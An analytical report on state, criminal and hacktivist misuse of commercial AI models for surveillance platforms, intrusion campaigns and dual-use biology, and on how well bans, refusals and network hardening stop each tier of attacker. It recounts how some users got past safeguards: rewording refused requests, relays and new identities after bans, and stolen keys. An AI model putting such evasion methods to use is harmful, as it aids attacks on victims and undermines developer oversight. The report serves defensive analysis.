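In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, relied mainly on Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Claude designed and wrote much of the software, but the platform itself uses a different model, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped his development work but left the platform running.

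Chinese police and security offices used Claude for paperwork about dissidents. One local state security bureau produced daily briefings on activists abroad, then wrote a manual on the method. The manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. In Iran, two units that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. One of them belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

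### Five explanations

Almost none of these users gave their reasons, so every explanation is inferred from what they did. Five motives seem plausible, and a group could have had several at once.

State-linked groups may have used commercial models because they were better. Open-weight models lag by only some months, but that may matter to a group that wants good software quickly. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a platform for virologists that served dozens of researchers, some of them at military institutes, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Its developers sent requests to Claude through American servers and used a competitor's more permissive model as a fallback for requests Claude would refuse, so they evidently preferred Claude whenever it would answer. But a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals worked for weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models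 because the stronger ones blocked the work. One of the two was already a year old, so open-weight models had probably caught up with it, and model quality doesn't explain that choice well.

The groups may have wanted the tools around the model more than the model itself. GTG-1002 built its campaign around Claude Code, and a Chinese municipal cyber police unit built its daily reporting on online opinion around the same tool. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, the security company TrendAI describes a suspected Chinese group running Claude Code during a live break-in, which it accessed through third-party relay services. But Claude Code can also run on other companies' models. An unidentified criminal who attacked South Korean banks in autumn 2026 ran Claude Code sessions on models from Zhipu and xAI, and used ARTEX mainly with a DeepSeek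 model (The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*). Now that free frameworks like ARTEX work with any model, ready-made tools are a much weaker reason to use a commercial service than they were in September 2025.

Individual operators or contractors may have chosen commercial AI services themselves. Someone with a deadline and no authority to order graphics processors will use whatever is available. The consultant in Mali fits this description, and Anthropic thinks contractors ran two of the Chinese surveillance operations, with low confidence for one and medium confidence for the other. Individual choice also looks more likely than an order from superiors in the hacking group whose members included two Chinese undergraduates. The security bureau's manual is evidence against this explanation, because using Claude had become office procedure there.

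Commercial accounts are also cheap and easy to replace. Resellers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. An Iranian actor, whom Anthropic doesn't tie to a government, developed malware and fake login pages through free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations. Cost is a poor explanation for a state agency's use of these accounts, because its budget is large and a hosted open-weight model can cost far less than Claude. A commercial account does save the agency the trouble of setting up and maintaining servers.

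Finally, requests to a popular AI service may look like ordinary business traffic. Anthropic lists cover as one of the benefits of a stolen key, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Its evidence comes mainly from criminals and from a political hacker who deliberately mixed his requests with those of the legitimate owners. For state groups the explanation is mostly inference, though MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE named its access codes after Microsoft's Copilot to avoid notice. But using a commercial service exposes an attacker's work to the company that runs it, so a spy who cared most about secrecy would use a private model.

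The explanations predict different behaviour as open-weight models improve, so the next few years should help to separate them.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What it predicts as open models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Indirect. Users went to great trouble to reach Claude and turned to other models when it refused | Commercial use falls as the gap narrows and returns when a closed model jumps ahead |
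| Ready-made agent tools | Good for 2025. Several groups built their work around Claude Code | Commercial use falls as free frameworks spread, even if a gap between the models remains |
| Operators' or contractors' own choice | Some direct evidence, in Mali and in the suspected contractors | Commercial use continues out of habit, then drops quickly wherever an agency forbids it |
| Cheap, disposable accounts | Direct evidence of the market, but weak as a motive for a rich agency | Groups move to whichever hosted model is cheapest, open or closed |
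| Blending into ordinary traffic | Direct for criminals and a political hacker, mostly inference for states | Commercial use continues however good open models become |

Two cases suggest that some users divide the work. The researcher linked to the Chinese military and the consultant in Mali both had Claude write the software, then connected the finished system to a model on local computers. A user can ask a foreign company for programming help without handing over the intelligence that the program will later process. If that was their reasoning, they used Claude because it was better at programming, and they would move development to private models too once those were good enough. The hacking groups GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were less careful. They had Claude handle their victims' stolen data, so Anthropic could see what they took.

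### The users nobody sees

These cases are a biased sample because an AI developer can catch only people who use its models. A list of caught attackers will therefore contain mostly users of commercial services, even if those users are a minority of attackers. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of GTG-1002 that it can see only how people use Claude.

Known cases could greatly overstate the share of state groups that use commercial AI services. Suppose 100 state groups use AI, 20 through commercial services and 80 on their own computers. Developers catch half of the 20, while only four of the 80 make a mistake that lets an outsider find their model. The public would then know of 14 groups, and 71% of them would be users of commercial services, though the true share is 20%. If 80 groups used commercial services and 20 used their own computers, the same detection rates would put the commercial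 share of known cases at 98%. Most known cases could therefore involve commercial services whether most state groups use them or only a minority do.

People outside a group usually learn about its private models by luck. Anthropic knew about the Chinese researcher's internal model because the researcher used Claude to work on the connection to it. Google's analysts learned of a system that used both commercial and local models because someone had left its server exposed. They haven't tied it to a state, though it contained comments in Russian. Even a victim's records may not show which model the attackers used. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, in one operation against organisations in Taiwan, researchers reconstructed how the attackers' agents had divided up their work but couldn't determine which model they ran on. Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort, who described the case,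 warns against inferring what the Chinese state has from what analysts saw in one operation.

The developers' choice of which cases to publish adds a second bias. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, not typical. Martin points out that the company published no overall figures on the misuse it detects, so its reports can't show whether state use of Claude is rising or falling. The reports do show that states have used commercial services for serious operations, so access restrictions have some relevance to strong attackers, but they can't show whether those attackers needed the services.

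### What a ban costs a state group

The virologists' platform is the best measure of how quickly a determined user regains access after a ban. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay network behind them. The operator had access again within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator's customers kept reaching Claude through companies whose agreements prevent anyone from storing the content of requests.

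A simple calculation shows when delays like this add up. If a group works for *t* days before the developer detects it, and then needs *d* days to get going again, each ban costs it the following share of its time:

$$\text{time lost} = \frac{d}{t+d}$$

Suppose recovery takes 14 days. A group that the developer catches every six months loses about 7% of its time, while one caught every 30 days loses about 32%. But if the group can switch to an open-weight model in three days, it loses only about 9% of its time even with monthly detection. The formula leaves out the value of what a group has already finished. In Mali the consultant had completed a working platform, so the ban denied the intelligence service only later improvements.

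Refusals and filters can hinder a state group more than losing an account. The bird flu researcher kept access but had to use weak models for weeks, and Anthropic thinks those models gave mostly clerical help. Claude also refused some of the worst requests from Chinese and Iranian security users, but this protection was uneven. One Chinese user reworded a refused request and received guidance that named ten private citizens for police control. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of their surveillance software, because a request to write a web page or sort a database looks harmless.

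### What monitoring revealed

A state group that uses a commercial model may reveal to a foreign company what it is working on. In 2025, Anthropic learned which organisations GTG-1002 was attacking in time to warn them. Anthropic could also describe GTG-20006's tools, its targets and the process that rebuilt its malware, whereas a victim sees only the version of the malware that reaches it.

This source may add the most to what is known about weapons programmes. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators reconstructed them from recovered hardware and public sources. In 2026 Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and learned that its plans included a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude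 to help find out why. An outside investigator would have had trouble learning of the failure so soon. Anthropic banned the group, but by then it had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

Account records can also support deterrence by helping victims identify the attacker. They may reveal an operator's language, employer or tasks, as they did with the Chinese users who described their jobs to Claude, but they won't always identify a government. For example, Anthropic suspected, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria.

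A developer that closes an attacker's account can no longer see what the attacker is doing, but leaving it open to learn more helps the attack. Anthropic bans the accounts it finds and shares what it has learned with governments and other companies. After the virologists' platform returned, Anthropic learned more about it, including that it now sent biology questions to more permissive models and that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic hadn't planned to learn more this way, and doing so meant giving the researchers more help with their writing.

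Stricter restrictions could also drive state groups to models that nobody monitors. Defenders would lose the most if the groups were using commercial services out of habit or convenience, since the models would have given them little extra help while exposing their work. If they came for the better model, each month of access gave them capabilities they couldn't yet run on their own systems, and shutting them out would be worth some loss of intelligence about them. As open models improve, a ban hurts attackers less and they have less reason to return to commercial services, so developers should expect to learn less from their users over time.

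Public information about misuse also depends on companies' willingness to publish it. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works at Google, worries that bad publicity will discourage them. He points out that the public knows about the misuse of Claude only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed it. "If we don’t incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they’ll stop," he wrote.

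When no AI company is monitoring an attacker's use of AI, investigators will have to look for evidence in the victims' systems. That is where Microsoft saw Storm-0940's activity, which affected several ConnectWise customers, as Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*. For now, attacks run with AI frameworks are fast but noisy, and leave recognisable traces. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects them to become stealthier, and expects sophisticated attacks that need no human to appear within three to six months.

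## Whether AI lets weak attackers do what strong ones do

Giving each tier of attacker its own defence works only if the tiers keep different abilities. A developer that prepares for extortionists and leaves intelligence services to governments assumes that an extortionist can't do what an intelligence service does. In hacking, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individual hackers, and that the two now differ mainly in what they want. There is much less evidence for biology, and most of it suggests that the assumption still holds.

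### What has become cheaper

Anthropic argues that the work between choosing a victim and using the stolen data now takes much less effort, because AI agents do much of the searching, tool-building and sorting that used to take a team. People still choose the targets, decide how to make money from them and check the results. Anthropic doesn't claim that individuals can carry out new kinds of attack. The operations it describes relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and equipment whose owners hadn't installed updates.

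The effect is easiest to see with a criminal who wants money. An attack is worth trying if

$$P \times V > C$$

where *P* is the chance that it succeeds, *V* is what a success would earn and *C* is the cost of trying. Suppose a small clinic would pay a ransom of $20,000 and one attempt in twenty succeeds, so that an attempt earns $1,000 on average. If an attempt takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time, nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the clinic becomes a target, though it is no easier to break into than before. Anthropic expects something similar, because AI lowers attackers' costs and leaves their potential earnings largely unchanged.

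This change raises *R*, the number of attempts, in the formula for expected harm. If AI instead let a weak attacker break into well-defended organisations, it would raise *P*, and only that would make the lone extortionist resemble an intelligence service. Anthropic's claim covers both changes, but its cases are better evidence for the first.

### Who the attackers were

The best example of a weak attacker is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software, running the whole campaign for a month on stolen API keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found the hacktivist had reached the internal systems of at least 14. The stolen data included details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that revealed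 people's political opinions.

Claude helped the hacktivist exploit a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites. It also helped build a search engine holding tens of millions of records from this and earlier thefts. Anyone who found it on the dark web could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. Mali's intelligence service similarly got its surveillance platform from one consultant working with Claude, but the hacktivist had no government backing.

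The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates started from a stronger position, since the group had already carried out several large thefts. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, then posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

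Anthropic found that these operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into and left the details to the AI, so AI was replacing some of their skill as well as their labour. But they were careless in ways a good intelligence service would avoid. One exposed a server's address and the access codes for the accounts that ran the operation.

The third case is harder to classify. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated search for software flaws. Anthropic attributes the same operation to several Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, and identifies two of them as students. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so at least one was nearly a professional.

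The group targeted about 50 organisations and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. One of its automated processes examined network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and attackers prize them because no fix exists. In a separate project, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a security product by testing them in its own laboratory. It also collected foreign military documents that matched the priorities of state intelligence. The two students' age and circumstances put them in the low tier, but the group's aims look like those of a state.

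SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that in under six hours, a criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login credentials on a mass scale. Google's researchers think AI lets such groups work at a scale more typical of state-backed ones, though the six-hour figure doesn't measure how much TeamPCP stole. Since March 2026, the group has also tampered with public repositories from which programmers download shared code. It has released some of its malicious software for anyone to use, and Google expects others to copy its methods. Weak attackers can therefore catch up by using stronger groups' tools, even without a better AI model.

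The method that GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, used in 2025 has also spread. Anthropic says that free software now reproduces much of the system the group built around Claude, and that hackers of every type it investigated have adopted the method. The Russian-linked group that automated the upkeep of its malware used methods similar to those of the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates.

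Of these attackers, only the hacktivist clearly belongs in the low tier. The other cases show that AI can help a competent small group work faster and handle more victims at once, but not that it can turn beginners into a competent group.

### A year of banned accounts

There are only a handful of September cases, but an earlier study covers a larger group of attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They found 13,873 uses of 482 techniques.

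The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may reflect better detection, but the attackers also changed what they asked for. Use of AI to find accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

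Skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques attackers used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score.

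This seems to support the view that the tiers are converging, but the way Anthropic chose the accounts probably exaggerates the convergence. An account entered the sample only if Anthropic noticed it, banned it, and knew enough about its activities to match them to the catalogue. A beginner who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up would rarely qualify, so the beginners in the sample had probably got further than most. Also, the number of techniques measures the kinds of help people sought from Claude, whether or not the resulting attacks worked.

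The scoring method also makes weak and strong attackers look more alike than a calculation of expected harm would, because Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score, whereas the traditional method multiplies them. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1. A novice scores 0.1 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.5 for harm, and an expert scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.57, but multiplying the parts gives the expert three times the novice's score. Guru and colleagues had a good reason to add the parts, since they wanted to notice an inexperienced user who accidentally produced something dangerous, or malware that hadn't yet harmed anyone. They say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

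The study also indicates how unusual the September cases are. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malware, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. Those 54 had the highest average risk score of any large group, 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole sample. Until March 2026, then, most attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it inside their victims' systems.

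GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It was dangerous because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for a person. If that software was the main difference between this state-sponsored group and ordinary criminals, free copies of it should narrow the gap quickly.

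### What British intelligence expected

In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence arm of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, estimated how much AI would help different kinds of attacker over the next two years. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so its evidence isn't limited to the users of one company's model. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* gives the following estimates, on a scale of minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

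| Stage of attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
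| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Weak attackers can account for most of the additional successful attacks that AI makes possible without catching up with strong ones. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a state team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance has tripled, but from such a low base that the gap between them has widened from 39 percentage points to 47. If 1,000 novices and ten state teams each try once, AI adds, on average, 20 successes among the novices and one among the state teams.

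In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open models, and novices to gain from a low base, partly by buying tools from skilled criminals. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

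Some of these forecasts have not held up well. By March 2026, low- and mid-skilled attackers were using Claude for live operations, though in 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to give the least skilled attackers no help in moving through a network. The 2024 assessment covered only two years and assumed no major breakthrough in AI, which partly explains the difference. The forecast about automation has been more accurate, since people still made the main decisions in the real operations that Anthropic described.

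The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, together with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the agency thinks states such as China and Russia are highly likely to remain the greatest threat. It has also seen Russian hackers retrain open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. A state service and a hacktivist may therefore now start from the same public model, which narrows the gap between them, although the state can still add better training data and more skilled staff.

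The NCSC expects AI to change how fast and how widely attackers work more than it changes their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Old weaknesses still matter most. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of genuine accounts. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency expects AI-powered malware to play a part in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. If that happens, a middle-tier attacker will have used AI to do the kind of damage people usually fear from states.

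So far, most attackers of critical infrastructure appear to work for governments. In a 2026 lecture at the defence think tank RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive Richard Horne said that his agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May, and believed about 75% of them had links to states (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). If AI had made all attackers equally capable, we might expect ordinary criminals, who are far more numerous, to account for a larger share. But criminals may prefer victims who pay, and investigators may have relied partly on an attack's sophistication when they attributed it to a state. If Anthropic is right that sophistication no longer identifies the attacker, some of those attributions could be wrong.

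### How far the tiers have merged in hacking

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. One person or a small group can now do an amount of work that used to take a team, at least against organisations with ordinary defences. It's less clear how often they succeed, because a list of notable cases, like Anthropic's, leaves out amateurs who failed. Such a list would include the same three successful amateurs whether 30 people had tried (a 10% success rate) or 30,000 (0.01%).

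Anthropic says these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but this too is its analysts' judgement, since nobody ran the same campaigns without AI to check. ShinyHunters' earlier thefts show that criminals could already break into large companies. AI probably made the group's affiliates faster and let each of them handle more victims, but the report doesn't separate that effect from the group's existing skill.

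Most of these breaches also fell far short of catastrophe. Victims lost personal data and some faced extortion, which can do lasting harm, especially to people whose political opinions became searchable. But none of the criminals or hacktivists described above is known to have shut down a hospital or a power grid. The closest case was at an energy company, where the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic also points out that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

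The main way weak attackers could still catch up with strong ones is by becoming able to breach well-defended targets. AISI's tests with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the models took over a simulated network with strong security, suggest that this could happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said they also give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

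AISI tested the best models without safeguards, and weak attackers still can't easily get them in that form. One Russian-speaking criminal group had stolen 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. In 2026 the group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, partly in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt to reach the model failed. The group did steal keys for models already on sale, so limited release kept the newest model from a middle-tier attacker but did little to cut off its access to AI.

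Defenders against hacking can still divide their defences by tier of attacker, but budgets and staff numbers have become poor guides to how much damage an attacker can do. A developer therefore can't assume that a lone user will do only small harm, and a hospital can't assume that an intruder who moves quickly through many systems at once works for a state. Attackers still differ in other ways, including their aims. Police can arrest a hacktivist who has a state's tools, a criminal group still needs victims who pay, and an intelligence service may want to read one file for years without anyone noticing. These differences matter more for deterring attackers and limiting damage than for keeping attackers out.

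### A randomised trial with novices

An AI agent can carry out much of a hack itself, so its user needs less skill, but a biological attack requires someone to do laboratory work by hand. That person has to understand the model's advice, handle the materials and notice when something has gone wrong. AI models already do better than experts on some written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments, but those tests don't measure whether a novice could use the answers.

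In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested this directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models or ordinary internet resources. The tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues preregistered their plan, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned who had used AI.

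About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the whole series of tasks, a difference too small to mean anything by itself. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it by about a quarter.

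That uncertainty grows when an attacker has to complete several tasks in a row, as in the risk-chain model. If AI made each of three tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, people would complete all three about 2.7 times as often, provided the success rates started low enough to rise that far. At the lower end of the interval, they would do so less than half as often as without AI, and at the upper end, 18 times as often. We can't tell from the trial which end is closer to the truth, though the small number who finished the whole series gives no sign of a large gain.

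The trial has some bearing on Righetti's scenario, in which AI raises the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points. A rough calculation from the two completion rates puts the effect of AI in the trial between 10 points worse and 7 points better. A 10-point gain therefore looks unlikely for these models, under these conditions. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants differed from those in his scenario.

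The main reason not to rely on this result for long is that the trial used models from the middle of 2025, and AI companies have since released much better ones. Novices may also become better at using them. The trial's results are consistent with AI helping novices a great deal by 2026, and there seems to be no published trial of the same kind with newer models.

### Scientists who already had laboratories

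If AI were closing the gap in biology, we would expect some of the people using it to attempt dangerous work to be novices. Anthropic's September report includes five biological cases, among them the virologists' platform and the bird flu research. The users in all five were working scientists, several in programmes with state support. Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. It also examined 30 days of use by people associated with the institutions of adversarial states, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served a weapons programme.

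These users already had what a novice lacks, including training, colleagues and, in at least some cases, access to dangerous pathogens. AI that helps them more than it helps beginners would widen the gap between the two groups. Anthropic tested its 2025 models and found them well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give this assurance about its current models, but it does not say that Claude is making a biological attack imminent.

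The report describes no novices, but this is only weak evidence that none tried. Anthropic designed its biological filter mainly to stop novices, so it may have blocked their requests before there was much to report. The company also chose the report's five cases as illustrations. But novices should be easier to catch than scientists, since Anthropic notes that people who openly state a wish to do harm are usually not very sophisticated, while skilled users hide it. If many novices had been getting far with Claude, the company would probably have seen at least some of them, though it might have told the police and not the public.

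In biology, AI does not yet appear to let weak attackers do what strong ones do. In 2025 it gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory, and the people known to have used it for research with military potential in 2026 were already trained. Refusing to help novices may therefore have prevented little harm so far, while checks on skilled users matter more than they would if the threat came mainly from lone amateurs. This assessment would change if AI-directed laboratory robots became cheap enough for small groups, or if a new trial found that novices with current models completed the whole series of tasks far more often than those without.

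## Which attackers hardening stops

Only some hardening measures work against every attacker, although people who want to harden society first argue that all of them do. Others stop roughly the same people as a chatbot's refusals, and a state gets past both because it has its own supply of whatever the defender is withholding. A hospital faces both extortionists and intelligence services, so it needs to know how well each measure works against each of them.

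### An intruder who gave up on well-defended targets

The clearest evidence about a weak attacker comes from Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026). It describes a Russian-speaking intruder, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon saw no sign that the intruder had used a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords.

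Amazon rates the intruder's skill as low to medium. At least two commercial AI services made up for much of the missing skill by writing tools and planning attacks. The tools were so numerous and varied that an investigator would normally have suspected a well-funded development team. The intruder gave one service a complete map of a network they had already entered, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the systems they still couldn't access.

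The intruder took complete password databases from several organisations, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. They wrote in their notes that victims had fixed the flaws, closed the entry points, or ran software the attack didn't apply to. They concluded that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". They couldn't repair a failed attack or think of another approach, so they moved on to easier victims. Amazon learned this because the intruder kept plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could open.

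Here access restrictions failed against the kind of attacker they suit best, while ordinary maintenance worked. This is only one case, and Amazon sells some of the security services it recommends in the same post. The result may also soon be out of date, because better models can supply some of the skill the intruder lacked. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks from published Firefox fixes, though installing the fixes would block them.

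An attacker blocked by one organisation may attack another instead. How often that happens depends on what limits the attacker. The password-guessing ran automatically against exposed firewalls around the world, so the intruder had few untried ones left, and each owner who added a second login check probably reduced the total number of break-ins. Work inside a network took more of the intruder's time. If 600 networks are open and the intruder has time for 50, hardening 100 of them doesn't reduce the number of victims. That number falls only once more than 550 are hardened.

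### Fixing known flaws and strengthening logins

Installing a published fix removes a known vulnerability for every attacker. Amazon's intruder was trying flaws with official numbers dating back to 2019, so even slow maintenance would have helped. Criminals in the middle tier are quicker. Anthropic describes groups that race to use a newly published flaw against as many systems as possible before the owners update. A hospital that installs fixes every 90 days leaves each new flaw open for 45 days on average, which is plenty of time for such a group.

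States use known flaws too, because they are cheaper than zero-days. A state with a zero-day can get into a fully updated hospital, but each use gives defenders a chance to discover the flaw. Suppose an intelligence service has five zero-days and can use each against 20 targets before somebody notices. It can then reach 100 fully updated organisations, so it has to choose them carefully, but it can use known flaws against thousands that haven't updated. Prompt updates therefore protect the hospital from a state with only a passing interest in it, but not from one determined to get the minister's file.

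A second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a physical key, would probably have kept Amazon's intruder out of most of the 600 firewalls. It does less against the middle tier. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole access tokens, so a second check at login would not have stopped them. GTG-20006, the Russian-linked espionage group, used the genuine sign-in process of people's email service to deceive them, then registered its own devices with their organisations. Stronger logins stop most weak attackers and push the others towards deceiving staff or stealing from suppliers.

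### Limiting an intruder who is already inside

Network separation divides an organisation's systems so that someone who enters one part can't reach the rest. It works however the intruder got in, whether through a zero-day or a stolen password, and each barrier adds a step to the attack. In the risk-chain model, extra steps hinder weak attackers far more than strong ones, such as an intelligence service that may have months to get through them.

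Separation protects only data that stays inside the hospital. The ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software company took its customers' data without having to enter the customers' networks. If a supplier stores the hospital's records, the supplier's defences matter as much as the hospital's.

Products that recognise known malicious programs are of limited use against GTG-20006, which kept rebuilding its own. Some of its malware also blocked the security updates that the victim's machine needed to recognise new threats. Recognition has limits even against weak attackers. The intruder Amazon described used free tools that legitimate security testers also use, so finding one is little evidence of an attack. Amazon advises defenders to look instead for unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected place.

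Noticing an intruder helps only if someone acts before the attack is over:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{attack}}$$

ShinyHunters affiliates once took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An organization whose staff read alerts the next morning would have been too late to stop them. The same staff would have much longer to catch a state spy who plans to read a minister's email for a year, and catching the spy after two months would still prevent ten months of reading. Slow detection can therefore be more useful against a patient state than against a criminal in a hurry, provided the staff detect the state's spying at all.

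Offline backups work equally well whether a criminal has locked a hospital's records or a hostile state has wiped them. Amazon's intruder went after backup servers, which would make sense before a ransomware attack, so backups have to be kept out of an intruder's reach. AWS recommends copies that even an administrator can't alter. ShinyHunters threatens to publish what it steals, so its victims can still face extortion after restoring every file.

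### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Defenders can also look for zero-days themselves, since a flaw that they find and fix is no longer of use to the state that was saving it. Suppose a state holds *k* zero-days in a product, and defenders find and fix a share *s* of all the flaws in it, chosen at random. The chance that the state is left with nothing is

$$\Pr(\text{no zero-day left}) = s^{k}$$

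A state needs only one unfixed flaw to get in. If defenders fix 90% of flaws, a state that holds one will be shut out nine times out of ten, but a state that holds ten will lose all of them only 35% of the time. If defenders fix half, a state that holds ten will almost always keep at least one.

The formula is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which is more likely when both use similar AI models. There is a little evidence of overlap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. Nobody outside intelligence services knows how often defenders find flaws that a state is keeping secret for its own use.

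Another approach is to remove code that strangers can reach, without knowing whether it has flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, Claude found about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature that anyone could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had switched the feature off. The maintainers' changes cut the code that strangers can reach in a standard installation by roughly a fifth.

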